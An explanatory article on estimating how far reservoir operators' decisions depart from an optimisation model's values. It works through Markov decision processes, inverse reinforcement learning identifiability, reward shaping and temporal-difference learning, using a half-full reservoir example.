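# Learning operators' value corrections from observed behaviour with reinforcement learning

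## What is an operator's value correction?

People who run reservoirs, bus fleets, hospital wards and robots often use optimisation models, software that computes which decision should work best in the long run. They do not always follow its recommendations. For example, a hydropower reservoir manager's software puts a price, called the water value, on the water behind the dam each week and compares it with what that water would earn as electricity today. Some weeks the software recommends releasing water and the manager holds it back.

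Käki, Kemppainen and Liesiö (2019), in *What to do when decision-makers deviate from model recommendations?*, worked with hydropower planners and argued that the differences between recommendations and decisions carry information a company can use to improve its decision support. A manager who holds water back acts as if a fuller reservoir next week were worth more than the software computed. An operator's value correction is the amount one has to add to the model's value of a future situation to make the operator's choice look like the better one.

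The tools for measuring an operator's value correction come from several fields. Reinforcement learning studies how to learn good decisions from experience. Structural estimation, a branch of econometrics, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, infer preferences from recorded choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the last two began separately and converged on much the same mathematics.

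### The price of stored water

Water in a reservoir is free, but using it now has a cost because the same water can't generate power in a dry month later. *Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026), a study of a dam in the Senegal River basin, defines the water value as the reduction in expected future operating cost from storing one more unit of water. This value changes with the expected inflow, the reservoir level, demand, and the cost of the power stations that would otherwise have to run, and nobody sets it as a tariff.

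According to a project summary from the Research Council of Norway, an operator should keep water if its water value exceeds the benefit of using it now, and otherwise generate. Affognon and colleagues derive a more detailed rule for cases where the release can take any size. The operator releases nothing if even the first unit would earn less than the water value, and runs the turbines at full capacity if even the last unit would earn more. Otherwise, the operator releases water until the earnings from another unit equal the water value.

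The idea is older than electricity markets. *Opportunity Costing in the NZEM* (Read, 2022), a report on New Zealand's power market, traces it to Pierre Massé's work in France in the 1940s and Stage and Larsson's in Scandinavia in 1961, and says that public utilities developed it to maximise national benefit. Read also observes that managers who have never met the theory apply a rough form of it whenever they slow their use of the stock before it runs out, or speed it up before they run out of room for the next inflow. The manager's judgement and the software's calculation therefore concern the same quantity, so it makes sense to ask how much they differ.

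The software's figure is itself an estimate. Nycander and Böhlmark (2025), in *Evaluation of Methods for Long-term Hydropower Planning in Electricity Market Models*, ran two models that are standard in the Nordic countries, EMPS and BID3, on the same fictitious power system and inflow scenarios. With default settings, EMPS valued water too low, so the reservoirs ran down and some demand went unserved. BID3 valued it too high, which led to unnecessary fuel costs. Calibration brought the two closer, but for a nearly empty reservoir EMPS still gave values as high as 2,400 euros per megawatt-hour, while BID3's were capped at 150 by a user setting.

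Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that a water value is right. At Manantali, two separate calculations gave water values within 3 per cent of each other, at around 80 dollars per megawatt-hour. But the inflow model behind one of them had an error of about 104 per cent at the dry end of the distribution (the tenth percentile), and Affognon and colleagues say this is the main thing to fix before anyone uses the method in operation. A manager who holds water for fear of a dry year would be disagreeing with that model about dry conditions, where it is least accurate.

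### The decision process and its solution

Formally, the manager's problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. The state s is everything about the present situation that matters for what follows. The action a is what the operator does, and the reward r(s,a) is its immediate payoff. The transition probability p(s'|s,a) is the chance that state s' comes next. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action.

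*Baseline hydropower generation offer curves* (Pearce, Khojaste and colleagues, 2025) sets up a simplified version of New Zealand's Waitaki system in this way. It combines 51 storage levels, four inflow regimes and the 52 weeks of the year into 10,608 states, with ten possible releases in each. As reservoir models usually do, it minimises costs (fuel burned, demand left unserved), which is equivalent to maximising rewards because a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

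A policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Researchers can estimate an operator's policy from a log, which is a fixed record of states, actions and successor states. The simplest way is to count how often the operator chose each action in each state. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that weights the next period's value, so a reward two periods away is multiplied by γ². Economists write γ as β in their papers.

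Two further quantities do most of the work. The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward when the operator follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the operator takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Both depend on the policy, and a value quoted without one means little. Without the superscript, V and Q refer to the best possible policy, and they satisfy the Bellman equation:

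V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

The sum runs over all possible next states s'. A state's value is the highest total of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any available action gives. The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, so solving it takes some work. Solving it from a known model is called dynamic programming, which has two classic methods.

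Value iteration starts from any guess at V, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess and repeats. Every sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the guesses converge to the only solution. Convergence can be slow. At γ = 0.95, cutting the error tenfold may take about 45 sweeps.

Policy iteration starts from a policy instead. It computes that policy's value exactly, by solving one linear equation per state,

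V^π(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ p(s'|s,π(s)) V^π(s')

where π(s) is the action the policy picks in s. Then it switches each state to the action with the highest Q^π, and repeats until no state changes. The procedure has to stop, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, because a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies. It usually needs few rounds, but each one is expensive. By the operation counts that Rawat and Rust give, a problem with 10,608 states and ten actions needs on the order of a billion operations for a sweep of value iteration and a trillion for a round of policy iteration, unless the problem has structure that allows shortcuts.

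### A half-full reservoir

A much smaller problem can illustrate a value correction. A reservoir is half full at the start of the week. The manager can release one unit of water, which earns 10 and leaves the reservoir low, or hold the water, which earns nothing and lets the week's inflow raise the reservoir to high. The optimisation model has computed a value function, the model value V_M, from its own rewards and assumptions about how the system changes. Its values are V_M(low) = 40 and V_M(high) = 50, and the discount factor is 0.95.

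| Action | Reward now | Next state | Discounted model value of next state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | low | 0.95 × 40 = 38 | 48 |
| Hold | 0 | high | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 | 47.5 |

The model recommends release, which scores 0.5 higher than hold. In the Bellman equation, the two scores are Q(half, release) and Q(half, hold). The larger score, 48, is the model's value for the half-full reservoir at this week's price.

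The reward of 10 depends on that price. Prices are drawn independently each week, so a high price this week does not help predict next week's. The figures 40 and 50 are averages over possible future prices, so they stay the same when the reward for releasing changes.

The table also contains the water value implicitly. Antares' *water values*, a manual page for a power-system simulator, describes the usual calculation, which estimates the savings from generating various amounts each week, works backwards from the end of the period to get the value of the whole stock at each level, and then takes the derivative of that value with respect to the stock. The water value is therefore the slope of V_M. In the example, ending the week with a high stock instead of a low one is worth 50 − 40 = 10 next week, or 9.5 today. Release earns 10 today, so it is better under the model. If a low price brought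 the reward for release below 9.5, holding would be better.

### Defining the correction

Now suppose that the manager holds at a reward of 10. "Value correction" is not an established term in any of the literatures involved, and the definition that follows is this text's own. Keep the model's rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor as they are. The value correction Δ(s) is the amount to add to V_M(s), state by state, so that the action the operator chose scores at least as well as every alternative. For an operator who chose a in state s, that means

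r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) [V_M(s') + Δ(s')] ≥ r(s,b) + γ Σ p(s'|s,b) [V_M(s') + Δ(s')]

for every other available action b. If the operator always does what the model recommends, Δ = 0 in every state will satisfy this. In the example, the hold requires 47.5 + 0.95 Δ(high) to be at least 48 + 0.95 Δ(low), so Δ(high) has to exceed Δ(low) by about 0.53 or more. A single choice gives only that inequality, and it takes many choices at different prices to narrow the figure down.

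Real operators are also less consistent than the inequality implies. A manager may hold one week and release the next in what looks like the same state, perhaps because they knew something the log does not record. Structural estimation handles this by treating the recorded state as only part of what the operator saw, so a decision that was definite to the operator looks random to an observer. The definition then applies to choice probabilities instead of single choices.

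The correction Δ measures how far the operator's choices depart from the model's valuation, but it does not imply that the operator is right. Because the definition holds everything else in the model fixed, Δ includes the effect of every source of disagreement: a goal that the model leaves out, a different expectation of next month's rain, a different degree of patience, or a mistake. Determining whether the operator or the model is closer to the truth requires evidence beyond the operator's choices.

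### Three meanings of "the operator's values"

People use this phrase for different quantities, and a method that recovers one of them need not recover the others.

An operator's value correction can mean the reward that the operator pursues. This manager might judge a week by revenue alone, or by revenue plus a full lake for summer visitors. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover this reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

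It can also mean the value of the operator's policy, V^π, which is the reward that running the dam this way accumulates over time under some stated reward function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes policy evaluation, which computes this value, from value iteration, which computes the value of the best policy. Given a log that includes rewards, temporal-difference learning can estimate V^π from the recorded transitions without a model of the river.

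It can also mean the continuation value that the operator's choices imply, V_M + Δ. The operator acts as if next week's reservoir were worth this much, whatever it later earns.

In the example, these move in opposite directions. Under the model, a manager who holds at this week's price can expect at most 47.5, however good the later decisions are, so the value of the policy drops below the 48 on offer. The implied advantage of a high reservoir over a low one rises from the model's 10 to at least 10.53. Someone trying to learn "the manager's values" could correctly report either result.

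The reward an operator pursues is also unknown. Suppose one manager fully agrees with the model about the future but would give up 1 of revenue to keep the lake up this week. Holding then scores 48.5 and release scores 48, so this manager holds. A second manager cares only about revenue, expects a dry autumn, and values a low reservoir at 39 instead of the model's 40. Release then scores 10 + 37.05 = 47.05 and holding scores 47.5, so this manager also holds. The log entry is the same for both, and both need a correction of the same sign, although only the second disagrees with V_M.

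Under some assumptions, the policy uniquely determines both reward and value. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) study a class of decision problems where this holds in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. They infer the value function from observed transitions, then compute the cost from it with an explicit formula. They note that in ordinary decision processes, a continuum of cost and value functions fits the same behaviour.

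AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, requires the same inference. For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward; Rawat and Rust give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Developers can instead have a system infer the reward from what people do. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A system that learns by watching people faces the same problem as someone reading the dam's log. It could mistake the second manager's bad forecast for a preference for full lakes and keep holding water after the forecast improves, or mistake the first manager's preference for a bad forecast and drain a lake that the manager wanted full.

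## What do choices reveal about values, and what do they leave open?

A manager who holds water once at a price of 10 shows only that Δ(high) exceeds Δ(low) by at least 0.53. A log of many such weeks also shows how often the manager holds, and a manager who holds in 95 per cent of them presumably values stored water more than one who holds in 55 per cent. To infer from that frequency how much a manager values stored water, an observer has to assume a rule for how choice probabilities depend on values, usually the softmax rule.

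### The softmax rule

Suppose the manager notices things each week that aren't in the log, such as a turbine due for repair. Let ε(a) be their effect on the payoff of action a. The manager picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The standard assumption is that these effects are independent across actions and weeks and follow a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a long right tail. Before the distribution is shifted to have an average of zero, the probability that ε is below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)), where σ is the choice noise scale.

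The choice probabilities follow in two steps. If ε(a) equals x, action a wins when every other ε(b) is below Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) + x, and the probability of that is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Averaging the product over all values of x, with the substitution u = exp(−x/σ), gives

π(a|s) = ∫ exp(−u Σ exp([Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)]/σ)) du = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

where u runs from zero to infinity and the sums run over all actions b, including a. With two equally good actions, each has probability one half. As σ shrinks towards zero, the better action becomes certain, and as σ grows, the choice approaches a coin toss.

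Rawat and Rust also describe a way to derive the same formula without hidden information, in which the operator maximises expected value plus σ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Because both explanations lead to the same formula, we can't tell from the choice record which is true.

### From frequencies back to values

Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

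σ ln[π(a|s)/π(a'|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a')

Economists call this the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Hotz and Miller. The left-hand side can be computed from only σ and the frequencies in the log. The right-hand side is a difference between Q values, and no amount of data can determine their level, because adding 1,000 to every Q in a state would not change how the manager chooses.

The inversion is most reliable when the operator often chooses each option, because the Gumbel assumption then matters less. If the manager holds 73.1 per cent of the time and σ is 2, the inversion gives a difference of 2, and normally distributed noise with the same spread would give 2.2. If the manager holds 99.9 per cent of the time with the same σ, the two assumptions give 13.8 and 11.2. If the manager never releases, the formula gives infinity.

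### What this says about the correction

In the definition of a value correction, the operator values the next state at V_M + Δ. Write Q_M(s,a) for the model's own score, r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V_M(s'). Substituting V_M + Δ into the inversion and moving everything known to the right gives

γ Σ [p(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a')] Δ(s') = σ ln[π(a|s)/π(a'|s)] − [Q_M(s,a) − Q_M(s,a')]

If the observer knows the rewards, σ and the transition probabilities, they can compute the right-hand side for every state and pair of actions. It measures how much more strongly the operator favours a over a' than the model does. But Δ enters the equation only through the difference between its expected values after the two actions, so the observer cannot detect any pattern in Δ that has the same expected value after every action.

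Adding the same constant to the value of every state never changes a decision, and there are usually other changes to the values that leave every decision the same. Releasing water does not change the date or the weather, so adding 5 to the value of every state in December has no effect on decisions. The Waitaki model of Pearce and colleagues has four inflow regimes and 52 weeks, so an observer could add a separate constant for each of the 208 combinations without changing any decision. Choices can still reveal how the correction varies with the storage level, which a hydropower planner wants to know because it gives the correction to the water value.

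V_M comes from a problem without ε, so it leaves out what a manager expects to gain from noticing useful details in later weeks. That expected gain is at most σ ln 2 in each two-way decision, or 1.39 when σ is 2. If it is larger from a high reservoir than from a low one, the correction Δ includes that difference as well as any disagreement.

### The half-full reservoir again

Suppose the log shows that the manager of the half-full reservoir holds in 73.1 per cent of weeks at a price of 10, and that σ is 2. The odds of holding are 0.731/0.269 = 2.72, whose logarithm is 1, so Q(half, hold) exceeds Q(half, release) by 2. The model puts hold 0.5 behind release, and with the same noise it would predict holding in 43.8 per cent of weeks. The correction has to make up 2.5 in today's terms:

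0.95 × [Δ(high) − Δ(low)] = 2.5, so Δ(high) − Δ(low) = 2.63

The manager acts as if a stored unit were worth 12.63 next week, 2.63 more than the model's value of 10. With 52 recorded decisions, the standard error of this estimated difference is about 0.66, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

The inferred correction also depends on the noise scale, σ. The same 73.1 per cent would imply a correction of 1.58 if σ were 1 and 4.74 if it were 4. Choices alone cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the scale of the noise, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the noise scale to 1 and measures rewards in those units. With a dam manager's log, we can estimate σ because electricity prices are rewards in known units. Suppose that at a price of 14 the manager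 holds in 26.9 per cent of weeks. The log odds of holding have fallen by 2, from 1 to −1, while the reward for releasing has risen by 4, so σ = 4/2 = 2. This works if the noise scale is the same at both prices and the manager values revenue at face value.

### A hidden reward that fits the same record

Another manager might accept the model's values of 40 and 50 but get an extra 2.5 from holding, perhaps because starting the turbines is a nuisance. Holding then scores 2.5 + 47.5 = 50 and releasing scores 48. The difference is again 2, so this manager holds in 73.1 per cent of weeks. At a price of 14, releasing scores 52, so the difference is −2 and the share is again 26.9 per cent. Observing choices at more prices would not distinguish the two accounts, because a change in price changes the difference by the same amount in both.

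A change in what happens to the water does help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that for one week, because of work on the dam, held water has a one in two chance of spilling, leaving the reservoir low. The price is 10. If the manager values a stored unit at 12.63, holding is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 12.63 = 6 more than ending the week with a low reservoir and no revenue, compared with 10 more for releasing. The difference is −4, so the holding share should fall to 11.9 per cent. If the manager instead has a hidden reward of 2.5 for holding, holding is worth 2.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.25. The difference is then −2.75, and the share should be 20.2 per cent.

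Each spill week gives only one decision, and an ordinary statistical test would need about 150 such decisions to tell 11.9 from 20.2 per cent reliably, or about 80 if the price were near 6.6, where the manager would be close to indifferent. The manager also has to know about the spill risk and believe the probability. Spill weeks separate the accounts only because the hidden reward is for the act of holding. If the manager got the 2.5 from seeing a full lake the following week, a spill would remove that too, and this preference would have exactly the same effect as a correction to V_M(high).

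### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

The turbine nuisance is one example of a general problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for a softmax operator, an observer can pick any value function v at all and find exactly one reward that makes v the operator's value function and reproduces the observed choices:

r(s,a) = σ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s')

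They explain this by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The Waitaki model has 106,080 rewards and only 95,472 numbers to infer them from, which leaves 10,608 free, one for each state.

The rewards that fit differ from each other in a way that researchers had already studied for another purpose. Designers of learning systems often add bonus rewards as hints, for example for getting closer to a goal. A careless bonus can backfire, since a learner paid for each approach and never charged for retreating can earn more by going round in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and for each move from s to s' add

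F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. It never changes which policies are optimal, and no other kind of bonus can guarantee that without further knowledge of the decision process.

The reason is that each bonus is later taken back. Suppose Φ(high) = 2.63 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. A manager who holds water gets a bonus of 0.95 × 2.63 = 2.5 this week for reaching high. The next week starts at high, which brings a deduction of 2.63, or 2.5 when discounted to this week. Along any path, the bonuses and deductions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the manager cannot change. Q(s,a) therefore falls by Φ(s) for every action, so the differences between actions stay the same.

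A value correction of the same size does change behaviour. It raises the value of arriving at high by 2.63 and no charge follows, so the holding share rises from 43.8 to 73.1 per cent. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values. The potential therefore works like a first guess that experience can override, whereas the correction describes values that the operator still acts on.

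For a softmax operator, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. Van der Laan and colleagues state that every reward producing the same choice probabilities is the true reward plus a shaping term averaged over next states. The ambiguity is much greater for an operator who always takes the best action. Cao and colleagues note that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

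### When the dynamics change

Shaping is harmless under any dynamics if the bonus depends on the state that the operator actually reaches. But IRL usually recovers a reward for each state and action, r(s,a), which includes the average bonus under the old transition probabilities. If the river changes, this bonus stays the same but the amount subtracted later changes, so the two no longer cancel.

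A reward can reproduce the log perfectly and still predict badly. Setting v = 0 in the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the simplest reward that fits any record, r(s,a) = σ ln π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed frequency scaled by σ. For the half-full reservoir at a price of 10, this is −0.63 for holding and −2.63 for releasing. Because this reward makes every state's value zero, what happens to the water has no effect on the prediction, and the predicted holding share in the spill week is still 73.1 per cent.

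| Situation | Stored unit worth 12.63 | Hidden reward of 2.5 for holding | Reward equal to σ ln π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Price 14 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Price 10, held water spills half the time | 11.9% | 20.2% | 73.1% |

An observer can use any of these to imitate the manager at the existing dam, but needs further assumptions or evidence to predict what the manager would do after the dam is rebuilt.

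### Fixing the reward of one action

The commonest remedy in econometrics is to assume that one action's reward is known in every state. This is the anchor action. Under the softmax rule, V(s) = Q(s,a) − σ ln π(a|s) for every action, so for the anchor action a₀

V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a₀) V(s') − σ ln π(a₀|s)

Each state gives one such linear equation, and V is the only unknown. Solving these equations gives the operator's value function, including its level, and the remaining rewards follow from the formula of Cao and colleagues. The method assumes that the observer knows γ and that the operator's expectations match the transition probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is also enough.

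For a dam, releasing water is the natural anchor because the market sets the revenue from it. In many applications, however, researchers set the anchor's reward to zero. To see what happens when the anchor is wrong, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, simulated a firm that enters and leaves a market. The firm pays 9 to enter and 5.5 per period to operate, and it recovers a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. They estimated these values from the firm's choice probabilities, once assuming that the scrap value was zero and once assuming that the operating cost was zero.

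| | Truth | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entry when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, after a flat entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, after a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

Both wrong models fit the original behaviour exactly and correctly predict the effect of a flat subsidy. But the model with no scrap value can explain the firm's willingness to enter only if entry is nearly free, and its estimate of the entry cost is negative. Cutting a negative cost by 10 per cent raises the cost, as a tax would, so that model predicts less entry.

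The problem also appears in real data. An earlier model of American farmers' planting decisions assumed that leaving land out of crops has no switching cost or benefit. Kalouptsidi and colleagues dropped this assumption and used farmland resale prices as a direct measure of the land's value to its owner. They estimated that taking land out of crops the year after a harvest costs an average of about 2,380 dollars an acre, and they rejected the earlier assumption. The two models agreed on how land use responds in the long run to crop returns. But the models predicted responses in different directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a fertiliser tax.

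Resale prices help because they provide a measure of V that is separate from the choice data. Reservoirs are seldom sold, so researchers studying them will more often have to look for variation in the operator's circumstances.

### Watching the same reward in different circumstances

The spill week is an example of such variation. Let h be the hidden reward for holding and D the difference in value between a high and a low reservoir. The ordinary weeks give h + 0.95D = 12. If the holding share in spill weeks is 11.9 per cent, those weeks give h + 0.475D = 6, so D = 12.63 and h = 0. If the share is 20.2 per cent, they give h + 0.475D = 7.25, so D = 10 and h = 2.5.

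Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If an observer knows how softmax operators with the same reward behave under two sets of transition probabilities or two discount factors, and the two settings differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant. Each setting alone narrows the reward to a family with one free number per state. The true reward belongs to both families, and the settings differ enough if the families share only that reward and constant shifts of it.

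Two settings can meet this condition and still be too alike to give a useful estimate of D. An error of 0.5 in the difference measured in either setting moves the estimate by about 1 when the spill probability is 50 per cent, but by about 10 when it is 5 per cent. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the estimate is only as stable as the system of equations behind it.

The variation can come from the manager's patience instead of from the river. A manager who cared only about the current week would hold in 0.7 per cent of weeks at a price of 10 with no hidden reward, and in 2.3 per cent with a hidden reward of 2.5, because the future would not affect the decision. Real managers are not that short-sighted, but comparing two with different discount factors can also help identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*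 (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which the choices of two such experts in the same environment determine the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies the discount factors as well. A single operator may be enough if the job has a known end date. Cao and colleagues show that changes in the operator's choices as the end approaches can determine a reward that stays the same over time, provided that the observer knows what the final state is worth and the actions have varied enough effects.

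All of these results hold only if the reward stays the same across the comparison, which is more plausible for one manager in two seasons than for two managers with different careers. The operator must also understand each setting and adjust fully to it, so a manager who carries old habits into the spill week would appear to have a hidden reward for holding.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh find that the number of environments a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, if it can choose the environments freely. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has a fixed list of environments and asks for each new demonstration in the one expected to add the most information. On a set of 100 random mazes, a version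 of their method matched with 20 demonstrations the result of cycling through the mazes for 100. It often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert that cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same.

The study's experts were simulated and followed the softmax rule exactly, with a noise level the learner knew. Its guarantee for new environments also includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove, because some parts of the reward don't affect the expert's choices in any environment on the list. A company could learn more about a river manager's values by having the manager operate a simulated river that it can reconfigure, since reconfiguring the real one would be impractical.

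### Predictions that do not need the full answer

Sometimes the ambiguity does not affect the prediction, as with the flat entry subsidy. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data. All these rewards give the same prediction when an amount fixed in advance is added to the reward of an action, which is why all three accounts of the reservoir manager agree at a price of 14. They also give the same prediction when an action is removed, as long as the remaining ones work as before. Their predictions can generally differ when some rewards change by a percentage, because the result depends on the level of those rewards, and when the transition probabilities change.

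One exception matters for hydropower. If the reward depends on outside conditions, such as the electricity price, only through a part of the reward that the data identify, such as revenue, then predictions also remain valid when those conditions start to move differently over time. An observer could therefore predict how the manager would respond to more volatile prices without knowing whether the manager has a hidden reward for holding water, but would still need to know this to predict the response to a leaking dam.

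Choices can also reveal how policies compare in value. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-frequency reward, which fails badly in the spill week, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the existing dynamics. For a given starting state, shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels when comparing two policies. A company could therefore find out which of two operating rules is better by its manager's own preferences without learning what those preferences are.

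The data may still give a range for predictions outside these classes. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for finding what the data imply about such predictions under mild restrictions. If the three accounts in the reservoir table were the only candidates, the holding share in a spill week would lie between 11.9 and 73.1 per cent, and ruling out the log-frequency reward would lower the upper end to 20.2 per cent.

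## What can temporal-difference learning get from a log that includes rewards?

Many logs record both the operator's choices and what followed, such as a week's revenue or whether a patient survived. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values from these rewards and the recorded transitions between states.

### Three updates from the same log

The simplest method, TD(0), keeps an estimate V(s) for every state and works through the log one transition at a time. It moves V(s) part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

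V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s') − V(s)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target r + γV(s'). Researchers call this update bootstrapping because the target contains another estimate, V(s').

SARSA applies the same idea to action values. It needs the state, action, reward, next state and next action, whose initials form its name. The next action a' is the one the operator actually took.

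Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Q-learning ignores what the operator did next and uses the action with the highest current estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max over b of Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)]

Suppose the current estimate of Q(half, hold) is 46. In one logged week, the manager held water with the reservoir half full, earned nothing and ended with the reservoir high. The manager released water the next week. The current estimates for a high reservoir are 52 for releasing and 54 for holding. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, SARSA's target is 0.95 × 52 = 49.4, so the estimate of Q(half, hold) rises from 46 to 46.34. Q-learning's target is 0.95 × 54 = 51.3, so the estimate rises to 46.53.

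Over many updates, TD(0) and SARSA approach V^π and Q^π, the values of the operator's policy, including its mistakes, while Q-learning approaches the values of the best policy for the recorded rewards. Rawat and Rust describe TD learning as a sampling version of the evaluation step in policy iteration, and Q-learning as a sampling version of value iteration. Q-learning converges if the step size shrinks slowly enough (1/t is slow enough) and every action occurs infinitely often in every state. A finite log cannot meet the second condition. Replaying it many times gives the right values for a river whose transition probabilities equal the log's frequencies, but it gives no information about actions the operator never took.

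SARSA's updates are noisy because each uses a single next action. Expected Sarsa uses the average over the policy's choices. If the manager releases from a high reservoir in 80 per cent of weeks, the average is 52.4 and the estimate moves to 46.38. Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, note that Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning when the policy being evaluated always picks the action with the highest estimate. They also tested QV-learning, which estimates V with TD(0) and uses it in the target for Q. In a simulated problem with four states, QV-learning learned the values of the policy that produced the data faster than Expected Sarsa, and the difference grew as the number of actions rose from 2 to 18. But its estimates were noisier, and Expected Sarsa would have done better with more training.

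### The operator's shortfall

The difference V(s) − V^π(s) is the reward that the operator loses, from state s onward, by not following the best policy for the recorded rewards. If the recorded reward is what the operator cares about, this shortfall is the operator's suboptimality gap. A manager who gives up revenue to keep the lake full for summer visitors has a revenue shortfall but may lose nothing by their own standard.

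The shortfall differs from the value correction Δ. The manager who holds in 73.1 per cent of weeks at a price of 10 acts as if Δ(high) − Δ(low) were 2.63. If the model is right, each hold loses 0.5, so the average loss from that decision is only 0.37. A manager with no correction and the same noise scale still holds in 43.8 per cent of weeks and loses 0.22 on average.

A manager whose understanding of the river is more accurate than the model can have a large Δ and no shortfall. The log's transitions come from the real river, so Q-learning would support the manager's choices even where V_M does not. The recorded rewards therefore provide evidence that the choices alone could not. A company can use its model to compute the value of the manager's policy and compare the result with the TD(0) estimate. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the model is wrong about the river or the rewards,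 and some of Δ may reflect the manager's better knowledge.

### Using the whole log at once

Small steps make poor use of a log that will not grow. Least-squares TD instead describes each state by a short list of numbers x(s), called features, such as the storage level and the season. It sets V(s) = w·x(s), a weighted sum of the features, and finds the weights w at which all the TD(0) updates in the log add up to zero:

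Σ x(s) [r + γ w·x(s') − w·x(s)] = 0

With K features, this gives K linear equations in K unknowns, which a computer can solve directly without a step size. If every state has its own feature, the solution is the exact value of the operator's policy under the transition frequencies in the log. With fewer features, the solution is approximate, but a problem with 10,608 states may then need only a few dozen weights.

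Because the Q-learning target contains a maximum, the values can't be found by solving a single linear system, so fitted Q iteration works in rounds. Each round computes the target r + γ max Q(s',b) for every transition in the log, fits a regression to those targets, and uses the fitted function to compute the next round's targets. This is a sweep of value iteration that uses the log in place of the transition probabilities. Fitted Q-evaluation follows the same procedure but replaces the maximum with an average over a given policy's choices, and researchers often use it to estimate how good that policy is.

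Deep Q-networks use a neural network for the regression and take small steps instead of completing each fit. If the same network produced both the predictions and the targets, the targets would shift at every step. The usual remedy is a target network, a copy that supplies the targets and stays fixed for many steps between updates.

### Why the estimates can grow without limit

TD learning can fail completely when it combines function approximation (states share weights), bootstrapping, and off-policy data, which comes from a different policy than the one under evaluation. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

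Two states that share one weight are enough to show this. Their estimated values are V(low) = w and V(high) = 2w, and every reward is zero, so the right answer is w = 0. If the log contains only moves from low to high, each TD(0) update adds α(2γw − w) to w, which multiplies it by 1.09 in our example. A starting value of 1 grows to about 5,500 after 100 updates. Each increase in w brings V(low) closer to the old target but raises the target by almost twice as much.

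If the log also contained an equal number of moves from high back to low, each would multiply w by 0.79, and the estimate would shrink to zero. A long log of the policy under evaluation has this balance, because a reservoir that reaches high must later leave it. When the learner is valuing a different policy, some of the return moves come from actions that policy would not take, so the two kinds of move may not balance.

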